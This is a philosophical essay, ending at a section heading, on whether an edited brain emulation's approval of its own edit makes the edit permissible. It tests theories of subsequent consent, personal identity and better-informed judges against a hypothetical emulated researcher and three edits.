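# Does an edited brain emulation's approval of its own edit show that the edit was acceptable?

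## An edited emulation that approves of its edit

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being, but philosophers discuss the idea, partly because it sharpens questions that drugs, surgery and psychiatric treatment already raise. One of these questions is how much approval after the fact should count. For example, an engineer could alter an emulation to make it think better, and the emulation could then report that it is glad. It is hard to know how much weight to give that report, because it comes from the mind the engineer altered.

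The usual description of the method comes from Sandberg (2014), whose *Ethics of brain emulations* proposed scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model with essentially the same internal causal structure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by whatever means, and "emulation" for one that reaches them through the same internal steps. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Similarly, if the diary model produced a statement that it was glad of some change, the statement would be a guess at what the diarist would write, while an emulation's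 statement would come from whatever produces gladness in the person.

Arguments about an edited emulation's approval assume that it has a mind, which it would need in order to consent or object. It is unclear whether an emulation would feel anything. Sandberg grants that the project depends on unsettled philosophy, including functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do, not what they are made of. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that if consciousness depends on the specific hardware of neurons, an emulation would have to copy the brain in much finer detail than its proponents suppose.

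Human brain emulation is a long way off. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that in September 2026 an international team published the wiring of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. People soon had "virtual flies" playing video games, but Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a group at Fudan University ran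 a human-scale simulation of 86 billion neurons in 2024, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of normal speed, but had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons expects a human brain on a computer within decades, but not within the next few years. A newer Stanford plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain relies on five years of data that scientists have yet to collect, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

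An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's workings, as opposed to a change through experience or argument. An engineer who weakens the connections that sustain a grudge is making an edit, while a friend who talks someone out of the grudge is using argument. Software makes editing easy in that anyone who can write to the stored state can change it. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza on the manager of a simulated world, who might adjust a mind's psychological parameters directly or go back to an earlier save point. But it would be hard to know everything an edit affects. Zanichelli and colleagues regard it as an open question which biological details matter to a brain's working, and their candidates include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that tune the activity of many neurons. An engineer who adjusted one of these to sharpen attention could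 unknowingly shift affection too.

People would want to edit emulations for mostly ordinary reasons. An emulation would inherit the distractibility and poor memory of the person it copied, and its lapses of attention would waste expensive computing time. Schons thinks a human-scale model would probably need all the computing power of a large datacenter, even with fairly simple digital neurons. Early emulations might also be damaged and need edits to repair them. Schons started from a worry about advanced AI and hoped that a system whose thought and behaviour came from human brains would act more in line with human values, though he is now less sure. Anyone who still holds that hope has a reason to want more capable emulations, but also a reason to worry if the edits that make them more capable change their values.

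### Ana and three edits

Suppose Ana is an emulated researcher whom no one has edited yet. She is thinking clearly and is under no pressure when she says she would refuse any change that made her care less about her sister. She does not say she would accept every other change.

Edit A improves Ana's concentration and changes nothing else. Edit B improves it by the same amount and also weakens her attachment to her sister. She remembers the same childhood and still wishes her sister well, but she misses her less and skips some of their calls. Edit C does what Edit B does and also disposes her to approve of the edit.

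| | Concentration | Attachment to her sister | Disposition to approve | Did she refuse it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Better | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| Edit B | Better | Weaker | Unchanged | Yes |
| Edit C | Better | Weaker | Strengthened directly | Yes |

After each edit, she says she is glad of it and would choose it again. She uses the same words in all three cases, so a listener could not tell from her words alone which edit she had undergone.

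Ana's approval has a different basis after each edit. After Edit A, she still cares about everything she cared about before, and she would complain if the edit had come between her and her sister. After Edit B, she could still complain about other things, such as trouble concentrating, but a complaint about her sister would have come from the attachment that the edit weakened. After Edit C, she would have said she was glad even if her concentration had got worse.

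Edit B is probably the hardest of the three to judge. Nobody tampered with Ana's disposition to approve, she remembers her earlier refusal, and she may have a sensible explanation for why she no longer agrees with it. An engineer might also make Edit B while trying to make Edit A. A long series of slight edits could also cause value drift, a gradual movement away from what a mind originally cared about, even if Ana would not have thought any single edit worth refusing.

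### Three jobs that approval might do

When Ana says "I am glad", she might be giving permission. Someone who consents to an act gives up her claim that others not do it to her, and she ordinarily does so beforehand, while she can still say no. Treating Ana's later approval as permission assumes that there can be subsequent consent, which is given after an intervention and makes it retroactively permissible.

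Ana's approval might instead be evidence that the edit was good, much as a patient's report is evidence about a new hearing aid. She is well placed to know whether she can now follow a long proof to the end and whether her days are more pleasant. The strength of this evidence depends on whether she would have said something else if the edit had gone badly.

Or Ana's approval might itself be part of what makes her life go well. On some theories, a person's life goes better for her when she endorses it or gets what she wants. If one of those theories is right, Ana's gladness directly adds to her welfare, whether or not it is evidence of any other benefit.

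People easily confuse these. Suppose a man goes abroad, and a friend sells his flat without asking, for twice what it was worth. The owner's delight when he comes home is excellent evidence that the sale was good for him, but it doesn't settle whether the friend had any right to sell the flat. Edit A is similar if the engineers never asked Ana. Her earlier statement did not rule the edit out, and she is a competent witness to its effects, but they still should have asked her. Now suppose instead that the friend got a bad price, and the owner sighs and says to consider the matter settled. If later words can ever release someone from a complaint, his do, but they are not evidence that the sale was good for him.

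Ana's approval of Edit C is not evidence that the edit was good, because she would have approved whatever it had done. Her approval may still matter to her welfare, since she is content with her life now. Someone who thinks that endorsement is part of a good life must either count her contentment in her favour or explain why endorsement installed by an engineer does not qualify. That explanation requires an argument about where a preference must come from for its satisfaction to count, which does not follow from the fact that her approval is not evidence.

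Whether the edit improved Ana's welfare does not settle whether it was permissible either. Suppose she had refused Edit B specifically, but her life after it goes better by every measure anyone proposes, including her own approval. Someone who believes that a refusal binds only when it serves the interests of the person refusing would have no objection, while someone who believes that a person has the say over her own mind even when she would choose badly would still object. The two could agree on every fact about how Ana is doing and still disagree about who had the authority to decide.

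Approval might also be counted twice. If approval is part of welfare, an edit that produces approval is a little better for doing so. Citing the same approval as independent evidence of further benefits would be a mistake, and for Edit C it would be the only evidence.

### Sandberg on volunteers and altered versions

Sandberg's paper is mostly about whether and how to create emulations, so he first discusses consent to scanning. The methods that look most feasible destroy the brain, so a living volunteer would be agreeing to something close to assisted suicide, with no guarantee that there would be anybody afterwards. Scanning a donated brain after death avoids that difficulty, but current law would probably treat the resulting emulation as the property of the institution that made it.

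Sandberg then discusses emulations that come out wrong. Some might have lives not worth living, or be unable to express their wishes. In a passage that the bioethics news site BioEdge quotes, he considers the view that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human in the same condition, we may not do it to the emulation. He points out that this could lead to a large number of emulation "patients" who need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. Stopping an emulation and storing its state would at least end any suffering without deleting anyone.

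Sandberg comes closest to Ana's case when discussing the advance directives that people might also leave about the treatment of their emulations. Someone might not want a version of herself with a personality disorder to succeed her. Yet once that version exists, it may have a right to its life and may regard its changed personality as the correct one.

His altered version is the product of an accident, not an attempt at improvement, but both cases have a wish recorded beforehand and a satisfied mind afterwards. That satisfaction is a reason against deleting the altered version, though it does not show that anyone was entitled to produce it. By the same reasoning, changing Ana back after Edit B, against her present wishes, would be a second intervention that needs its own justification, and that need would not excuse the first.

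Sandberg also explains why the question would be more pressing for emulations than for people with bodies. Their mental states, he writes in a passage Chomanski quotes, "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Chomanski bases an argument on this vulnerability. He imagines a device, hidden in a person from before birth, that lets whoever controls it alter her personality, intelligence and moods at will. He thinks creating a child with the device inside her would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, but plainly wrong in a world of cruel people. He concludes that the ethics of emulation is largely a matter of designing institutions that prevent the abuse of such power.

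That seems right, but it doesn't settle Ana's case, because even a perfectly just engineer would need to know whether justice allows Edit B. Chomanski observes that an emulation cannot accept or reject its own creation because it doesn't exist beforehand. But Ana existed before her edit and had already said whether she accepted it.

There are roughly four views on how Ana's later approval bears on her earlier refusal. Some hold that her approval works as late consent and makes permissible an edit that nobody had permission to make. Others hold that the edited Ana is the better judge, because she thinks more clearly and knows what life after the edit is like, so her approval is good evidence that the edit was good. Sceptics answer that approval the edit itself produced shows only that the edit changed what she prefers. A fourth view is that Ana before the edit and Ana after it each judge correctly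 by their own values, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which the later approval could overrule the earlier refusal.

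## Later approval treated as consent

Parents often override a child's wishes, expecting that she will thank them one day. Gerald Dworkin, in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, called this a wager that the child will later recognize the restrictions as wise. He used the term "future-oriented consent" for what the child will come to welcome, as opposed to what she welcomes now. If the idea also worked for adults, engineers who gave Ana Edit B over her refusal could say that her later gladness gave them the permission they lacked.

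Dworkin applied the phrase only to children. For adults, he asked what limits on their liberty fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own ignorance and weakness. In his clearest case of an adult actually consenting, the consent comes before the restraint. Before sailing past the Sirens, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he says later. If anything, that case favours Ana's earlier refusal over her later approval.

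Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the idea into a general account. Coercing someone for her own good seems to violate her right to non-interference, and Carter argued that a person can give up that right through actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, sets out Carter's conditions. The person may consent explicitly, either before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards to consent if someone asked her or told her something relevant. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, reports a further restriction, which is that the interference must not itself cause the later consent. The interferer may not brainwash the person, distort her desires, beliefs or preferences, or hide relevant information from her.

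John Stuart Mill thought that anyone could rightly seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and pull him back if there was no time to warn him. Treating the man's later approval as consent is an appealing way to justify this, because the rescuer then doesn't have to claim to know better than the man what is good for him. Researchers who enrol unconscious emergency patients and ask permission later rely on a similar idea, as does the psychiatrist Alan Stone's "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment.

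### Consent as not minding

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) tried to revive the idea that consent given after an act can make it permissible, which most philosophers had given up on. Everyone accepts that prior consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Chwang argues that each objection to subsequent consent is either a problem for prior consent too or a problem for neither. For example, people sometimes approve of something afterwards because they have forgotten how unpleasant it was, but they also agree to things beforehand without thinking about the drawbacks. In both cases the problem is that the person is ignoring relevant facts, whether she does so before or after the act.

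Chwang thinks that earlier writers on both sides created problems for their own arguments by treating consent and gratitude as the same thing. Dworkin wrote about what the child will "welcome", and Carter wrote about approval. Anyone who welcomes something wants it at least somewhat, but people often consent to things they do not want. For example, someone can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing they were going to their own favourite instead.

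People can also be glad of something without consenting to it. Van De Veer imagined a gang that knocks a man out and so keeps him off a plane that later explodes. The man is very glad he missed the plane, but he can still think the gang wronged him and demand compensation. In Chwang's own example, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of how things turned out and still ask the prankster to pay for her wet belongings. She probably owes him no gratitude either, because he didn't act out of good will. Segal (2025) observes in *Gratitude for What We Are Owed* that people tend to feel gratitude when others benefit them out of good will.

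Chwang argues that consent gets its force from the attitude of not minding. A person who doesn't mind an act gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation for it, even if she would have preferred it not to happen. Chwang leaves open whether she must also express the attitude. A graduate student once cited a draft of his paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and told the student so. He regards this as a clear case of subsequent consent because it involved no gratitude, which could have confused matters.

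By Chwang's definition, Ana does not consent to the edit just by saying she is glad of it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat her approval as permission. She could be glad and have no complaint about what the engineers did, or be glad and still say that they had no right to do it and owe her something. Husak describes a similar case in *Paternalism and Consent*. A man's wife leaves him, and he later marries a woman he loves more. He may come to think that his first wife did him a favour. But if the division of their property depended on whether he had consented to the separation, she could not claim that his present happiness amounted to consent.

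Suppose Ana also says that she doesn't mind that they edited her without permission and that she will make no claim against them. Chwang tentatively suggests that the everyday name for this attitude is forgiveness. He finds it hard to imagine forgiving a brother for a betrayal while also suing him, though he admits the intuition is weak. The suggestion seems to me mistaken, or at least risky, for a defender of subsequent consent, because forgiving someone implies that they did something wrong.

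If Ana says that she forgives the engineers, she implies that they wronged her, which they would not have done if she had consented.

### Whether later words can change an earlier act

Van De Veer mainly objects that a person keeps a right until she gives it up. Ana had not given hers up when the engineers made Edit B, so they violated it, and he finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how anything she does later could alter that. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about coming to not mind something after it has happened, and that the same attitude gives prior consent its force. He adds that people's powers often depend on the future, as when a bank lends someone money today because she is going to repay it.

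The loan comparison is doubtful. A loan is still valid if the borrower later defaults, so her power to borrow came from the bank's decision to lend, not from repayment. The rest of the reply shows that Ana can stop minding the edit, which nobody disputed. Van De Veer asked how her not minding could make the edit permissible, when it might only end the quarrel about it.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, explains why the timing of consent matters. A right not to be treated without consent protects a person by making treatment wrong unless she agrees, and it lets her control what others may do to her. The right would protect her very little if doctors could treat her first and see later whether she agreed. In an example Gunderson takes from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff, someone steals my property and I later approve, but my approval does not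 turn the theft into borrowing. Like Kasachkoff and Joel Feinberg, Gunderson concludes that apparent consent after the fact is closer to forgiveness or approval.

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, argues against Chwang with a case much like Edit B. A man needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly tells the surgeon that he does not want any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway. The man wakes up, loves his new nose and has no intention of pressing charges. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. In a second version, the man wakes up upset, but not enough to sue, and after a few years he no longer minds. Chwang's view would imply that the surgeon did not act wrongly, which Sun finds implausible.

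Chwang could accept that result, but it is hard to accept, particularly in the second version, where nothing has changed except that a man's anger has worn off. His example of the graduate student gives him little support, because nobody had told the student to leave the draft alone. In small matters where nobody has refused, "I don't mind" may simply confirm that the person would have said yes, but Ana had said no. Criminal law supports Sun's position. Witmer-Rich describes it as rejecting retrospective consent entirely, while recognising irrevocable consent given in advance in limited circumstances. This does not refute Chwang, because he is concerned with morality, not law.

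### Luck, and betting on a yes

Suppose a power failure destroyed Ana an hour after Edit A, before anyone had asked her about it. If the edit needed her later consent to be permissible, then the engineers did wrong because the power failed. Van De Veer made this objection using examples of lightning and car accidents.

Chwang answers the objection by distinguishing between judging an act by the facts as they turn out and judging it by what the agent could reasonably expect. Judged by the facts, subsequent consent depends partly on luck, but so does prior consent. Somebody might forge a patient's signature, so that a careful surgeon operates on a woman who had refused. Judged by reasonable expectations, the deceived surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither did engineers who had excellent grounds to expect Ana to say yes. The objection seems to count against subsequent consent alone only if one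 judges subsequent consent by the facts and prior consent by expectations.

That is a good reply to the objection as Van De Veer put it, but it makes Ana's actual words matter less. Chwang accepts that if reasonable expectations are what count, then strictly speaking authority comes from the justified expectation of consent, not from consent itself. In that case, whether the edit was permissible depended on the engineers' forecast, and nothing Ana said afterwards made any difference. The engineers could also easily improve the forecast by editing her to agree. If her actual later consent is what counts, her words do matter, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to make the edit. Husak makes this complaint about Dworkin's proposal, saying it is no use telling a father who is wondering whether to withhold his son's ice cream that the answer depends on what the boy will think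 in twenty years.

Chwang considers Mill's case of pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge a good example of predictable subsequent consent, but the rescue may be justified without that consent. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns his rescuers afterwards. His condemnation makes it wrong to stop him a second time, but the first rescue was still justified, as long as the rescuers did not know he would object, because he probably did not know about the danger and they had no time to tell him.

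The engineers had time to ask Ana. Even if later consent can make an intervention permissible, a doctor who relies on it when she could have asked first can still be blamed. She can only guess what the patient will say, and if she guesses wrong, she has treated the patient as someone whose agreement did not matter. Taking that risk needlessly is irresponsible even if the patient later consents, just as drunk driving is irresponsible even if the driver hits no one. This argument from medical ethics explains why the engineers should have asked Ana about Edit A, even though she had not refused it. It applies less neatly to Edit B, because Ana had already told the engineers her wishes, so they were not guessing.

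### Changes of mind

Kasachkoff pointed out that people appeal to subsequent consent only when someone has changed her mind, and asked what happens if she changes it again. Ana might be glad of Edit B in the first year, regret it in the fifth and be glad again in the tenth. It would be strange if the edit became permissible, then wrong, then permissible again as her view changed.

Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, so anyone who believes in prior consent already needs a way to decide which of several answers counts. He thinks it can't always be the last answer before the act, because a patient who refuses while sober and then agrees while drunk, a moment before the operation, has not given the surgeon permission. He reports two better proposals. Feinberg would go by the most voluntary decision, and perhaps by the earlier one if both were equally voluntary. Gerald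 Dworkin suggested that a later change of mind has no effect if the person explicitly said so when consenting. Chwang thinks both proposals face counterexamples, and he does not offer a solution of his own.

Neither proposal helps the engineers much. Ana was thinking clearly and was under no pressure when she refused, so under Feinberg's rule her later approval would prevail only if it were more voluntary than her refusal. Someone could argue that it is, since she now concentrates better, but that argument would rest on her being a better judge and not on her consent alone. If, as Dworkin suggests, an explicit clause can protect consent against later dissent, one could presumably also protect a refusal against later approval. Ana could have added to her refusal that nothing she said after such an edit should count in its favour.

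Dougherty (2013) argues in *Fickle consent* that present dissent overrides past consent. He describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and makes an appointment to have his ear pierced, but loses his nerve on the morning of the appointment. Alfred's friend knows that he always regains his courage later and will say that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty argues that giving priority to present dissent serves people best because it leaves them free to change their minds and reduces mistakes about whether they have agreed. He doubts that future consent exists, but invites those who believe in it to let present dissent override it too. The point about mistakes seems even stronger there, since it is easier to be wrong about what someone will say than about what she said.

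Chwang concedes something similar about sex. A man who goes ahead over a woman's refusal, expecting her to change her attitude afterwards, commits rape, and critics use this as an objection to subsequent consent in general. Chwang argues that the timing does not explain why this is rape, because it is equally rape if she agreed yesterday and refuses now. He thinks the explanation is that in something as intimate as sex, dissent outweighs consent given at other times. He thinks sexual relations need special rules, but does not say how far those rules extend. If intimacy and vulnerability give a refusal extra weight, it is hard to see why the rules would not also cover an engineer's changes to a person's love for her sister, which is at least as private as her body. So even a reader who accepts all of Chwang's arguments up to this point could conclude that Ana's refusal of Edit B outweighs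 whatever she says later.

### Consent that the edit caused

If later consent made an intervention permissible, a mad scientist could permissibly do anything to people, provided that he also brainwashed them into consenting. Rawls held that imposing a religious conversion on someone is not justified even if the convert later sincerely accepts the new faith.

Chwang first treats brainwashing as another change of mind. The victim said no before and says yes after, and any sensible rule for choosing between her answers will prefer the earlier one. He recognises that this does not cover children raised in a cult, who never had the chance to dissent from their upbringing. Children with ordinary good parents never had that chance either, and their parents also instil the values by which they later approve of how they were raised. To separate the two kinds of upbringing, Chwang looks at how the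 consent came about. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing the person's rational processes. The man at the bridge, by contrast, still uses his own judgement when he decides whether he minds that someone grabbed him. Prior consent needs the same restriction, since nobody may brainwash a patient into agreeing to surgery tomorrow. Chwang leaves the exact test "nebulous" and says that consent theorists will eventually have to work it out.

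Edits A and C are easy to classify without an exact test. After Edit A, Ana considers the change with the same values as before and a better ability to think it through. If she says she doesn't mind, the edit didn't produce that answer by bypassing her reasoning. Edit C directly disposed her to approve, so her approval is the kind Chwang means to exclude.

Whether Ana passes the test after Edit B depends on which step the test covers. The engineers did not change how she reasons from what she cares about to whether she minds. She can remember her refusal, compare it with her present life and conclude, perhaps after careful thought, that she has no complaint. If the test covers only that reasoning, she passes. But she reasons partly from a weaker attachment to her sister, which she did not arrive at by reasoning, so she fails if the test also covers how she came by the values she reasons from.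 Carter's restriction leads to the stricter answer more directly because it forbids the interferer to distort the person's preferences, though one would still have to decide whether every direct change to a preference is a distortion.

| | Carter's restriction | Chwang's test, applied to her reasoning only | Chwang's test, applied to her values as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
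| Edit B | Fails, if weakening an attachment distorts it | Passes | Fails |
| Edit C | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The narrow version of the test is hard to defend because it would allow a scientist to implant any values he liked, as long as he left the victim's reasoning alone and let her conclude for herself that she approved. The wide version needs some limit, though, because nobody reaches all their values by reasoning, least of all children.

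In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew proposes roughly the right kind of limit. In his example, Holt has never wanted children but has one under unjust pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay close attention to it. Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond, and Holt's preferences change. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt now agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective. He contrasts Holt with a person who always puts others first because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. Her preferences are also genuine, but they formed in a way that left her little room to make up her own mind, and involuntary hypnosis would leave her none.

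By this standard, Edit B is close to hypnosis, since Ana's attachment weakened without her thinking about her sister at all. It would have been different if her employers had unfairly sent her to work somewhere with poor communications, and over a year of missed calls she had slowly found that she minded the distance less than she expected. Other philosophers have detailed theories of when values instilled by someone else count as a person's own, and not all of them would draw the line where Pettigrew does. His example is also less useful to a defender of subsequent consent, because Holt's new preferences give force to consent to a second child, but Pettigrew does not say that they make the pressure to have the first one acceptable.

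### Whether the edited Ana can waive the earlier Ana's claim

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the woman who refused Edit B and the woman who approves of it are the same person. If they are different people, the edited Ana cannot excuse the engineers, just as her sister could not, because only the holder of a right can waive it.

Derek Parfit's example of a nobleman, which Sun discusses, illustrates the worry. A young socialist knows that he will inherit a fortune in middle age and suspects that he will be more conservative by then. He signs a document giving the money to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. Parfit thinks that when he does ask, she may plausibly see herself as committed to two different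 people. On that view, the middle-aged husband cannot release her from a promise she made to the young man.

Sun points out that the wife can feel this conflict without believing that her husband is literally someone else. Dougherty gives reasons for caution about the stronger view that he is. If every stage of a life were a separate moral being whose agreement others needed, it would be wrong to give a willing customer a tattoo she would later regret, because her later self never agreed to it. People also couldn't make promises that bound their later selves. The later selves Parfit describes last longer than this, since he separates them only where the psychological connections between them have become weak.

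Those connections are still strong after Edit B, which left Ana's memories and her work alone. People's attachments fade by that much in ordinary life, and their friends do not conclude that they have died. This counts against the claim that Ana's love for her sister was so central that she did not survive its weakening. So the edited Ana is probably the person the engineers wronged, and she can drop her claim to compensation or an apology. But being the same person does not settle the question Van De Veer and Sun raised, which is whether she can also make it true that the engineers did not wrong her.

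A mind has less standing to excuse an edit the more that edit has changed it. If a much larger edit turned Ana into a different person, that person could not waive anything on Ana's behalf, and the engineers would have ended Ana's life to begin another.

The same problem arises in medicine with advance directives, in which competent people give instructions for their treatment in case they later become unable to decide. In a 1988 article, Allen Buchanan considered the worry that dementia could break the psychological links between a patient's earlier and later selves so completely that the person who wrote a directive no longer exists, and her instructions concern somebody else. He thought this would rarely undermine a directive, because fairly weak links are enough to preserve a person, and damage severe enough to destroy even those links would usually leave no person.

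The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald) discussed Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. He thought that if she had signed a directive, while competent, refusing life-prolonging treatment in such a condition, doctors should follow it even though she was enjoying her life. In his view, her convictions about what made her life good as a whole still mattered, and she could no longer form new ones. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* describes him as respecting the autonomy of the dominant, competent part of a life, and as holding that overriding it would make the whole life worse. The same paper argues that a patient with dementia is at best weakly connected to the person who signed, and that anyone who bases the directive's authority on such connections, as the philosopher Jeff McMahan does, should conclude that doctors ought not to follow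 it.

Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, objected to Ronald Dworkin's conclusion on behalf of the patient as she is now, arguing that Margo has interests in the pleasures she still enjoys and that people who sign directives often know little about what life with dementia will be like. Franklin-Hall describes a gentler case, closer to Ana's. Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia, takes real joy in giving family heirlooms away to neighbours and friends. Keeping them in the family used to mean a lot to her. When her daughter reminds her of this, she tends to make a joke and change the subject.

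Ronald Dworkin's argument for following Margo's earlier directive over her present wishes depends on her having lost the ability to form a view of her life as a whole. The edited Ana still has that ability, so his argument does not support putting the earlier Ana's refusal ahead of the edited Ana's wishes. If the edited Ana now refuses to let anyone reverse Edit B, Dresser's concern for the present patient counts in her favour.

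Dougherty discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which people disagree about this sort of authority. The song of Egan's "Subtle Sirens" calmly shifts Odysseus's preferences without driving him mad, so that he sincerely and rationally wants to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks that Odysseus's men must then untie him if he asks, whatever he told them earlier. When Dougherty put the case to a conference audience, they voted 27 to 10 that the men could keep him tied up.

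Both disputes are about how to treat someone after a change. As with Sandberg's altered versions, settling that question does not excuse whoever made the change. Someone who had deliberately given Margo dementia could not defend himself by pointing to her cheerfulness, even if Dresser is right that doctors should protect the life she now enjoys.

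## The edited mind treated as the better judge

Even if Ana's approval comes too late to give the engineers permission, it may still be good evidence about the edit. Before the edit she could only guess what it would be like, but she has now lived both without it and with it, and she concentrates better than she did when she had her doubts. People usually trust someone in that position. Someone deciding whether to move from the city to the country would probably rather ask a neighbour who has lived in both than one who has never left the city.

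In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill relied on this kind of trust to test whether one pleasure is better than another in quality and not just in amount. He would consult people who know both pleasures well and can enjoy both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, it is the better pleasure. If they would keep it despite the extra discontent it brings, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is far better. Mill thought that such judges clearly prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, and that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even a more contented one. A fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question, just as the unedited Ana knows only one side when it comes to concentration.

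Mill wanted near-unanimity, or at least a majority when the judges disagreed, so one edited mind's approval would count for less than agreement among many.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Ideal-adviser theories give the better-informed judge an even larger role, because they identify a person's good with what a better-informed version of her would want for her. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) explains how philosophers arrived at this view. The simplest desire theory holds that whatever I want is good for me, which can't be right if I want a drug without knowing what it will do to me in ten years. An improved theory asks what I would want if I knew about all the lives open to me, had experienced them, could understand what I had learned, and chose sensible means to my ends. But that person might be very unlike me. Suppose an uneducated labourer's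 informed counterpart has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The counterpart's wish to tackle a hard problem has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer, so ideal-adviser theories ask what the counterpart would want for the labourer instead.

Peter Railton's solution was to treat the informed counterpart as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. The edited Ana is far from fully informed, but she comes closer to this standard than the earlier Ana did, because she knows what life after the edit is like and is less likely to lose track of a long argument.

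When Ana says she is glad, she is saying what she wants for herself now. Railton's adviser must instead say what she would want for the earlier Ana, in the earlier Ana's circumstances. Someone who now loves twelve-hour days of unbroken work might admit that such days would have made her former self miserable. Anyone who wants to use the edited Ana as a judge should therefore ask her what she would have advised, and why.

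Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, explains how someone could have reason to value a state that she could appreciate only after enhancement. He uses David Lewis's theory that something is valuable to a person exactly when she would want to desire it if she knew it perfectly and thought about it as clearly as she could. Nobody is yet acquainted with a mind much more capable than a human one, so some of what such a mind enjoys might already be valuable to us by Lewis's definition, even though we can't currently see why. In his contribution to *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (Hughes and Bostrom, 2007), Bostrom compares the opportunity to become such a mind to an infant's opportunity to grow up.

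This is probably the best argument for listening to the edited Ana, because it doesn't depend on her values having improved. If she finds after Edit A that following a proof from beginning to end brings her a joy she had never imagined, she may have discovered something the earlier Ana was already disposed to want.

In the same letter, Bostrom says there may be no reason to defer to a highly intelligent judge who is morally corrupt or lacks some sensitivity to value. If values depend on the person who holds them, he sees even less reason to defer, since the judge's values might not be ours. Lewis's theory has a similar limit when applied to edits. Clearer thinking can show Ana what she was already disposed to value, but Edit B also changed one of those dispositions. So when she reports that a weaker bond with her sister suits her, she may be describing only her new values.

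### Testimony from people who have changed

If other emulations had already undergone the edit, Ana could have asked them about it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on such reports. She was replying to L. A. Paul, who argued that nobody can rationally decide to become a parent by imagining what it would be like, because parenthood teaches people things they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about. Paul calls such experiences transformative. Harman thinks people can imagine parenthood fairly well, and she learned a lot about it from a close friend's baby before having her own child. But she argues that testimony would be enough even for someone who could not imagine it at all.

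Harman gives the example of a mysterious box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, and they are all glad they opened it. They don't seem deluded, and their lives look more fulfilling than before. Harman thinks someone who hears this can know the box is worth opening without knowing anything specific about the experience. Likewise, if everyone described the experience as horrible and seemed less happy long afterward, the listener could know not to open the box.

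Harman then considers the objection that people can reasonably be glad of something that made their lives worse. Building on a 2009 paper, she imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who correctly predicts that if she has a baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. The girl would be reasoning badly if she concluded from this that she should have a baby now. A student who expects to be glad tomorrow that she studied for an exam has a good reason to study, because she already cares about the exam. The girl does not yet have the love that would make her later gladness reasonable. People can be attached to themselves in the same way. A deaf adult may be glad she grew up deaf because she can't identify with the hearing person she would have become, but this doesn't show that a hearing life would have been no better for her.

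Harman replies that listeners can ask for reasons. They should doubt a mother's claim that her life is better if her main reason is that she would otherwise not have her son, but they can reasonably believe her if she has weighed what she gained against what she lost and what her life might have been like without children.

After Edit A, Ana can give good reasons for approving of it. She might say that she finishes what she starts and no longer reads the same page four times. Her testimony would be much weaker if she said only that she likes who she has become.

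Harman's method works less well for Edit B. The mother's new attachment shows up in her reasons, so a listener can allow for it. Ana, who has lost part of an attachment, might sincerely say that the missed calls were a drawback but seemed a minor one. Her answer would sound balanced, and a listener who did not know what the engineers had changed would have no reason to suspect that the edit had made the drawback seem minor.

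### Whether one mind can compare both lives

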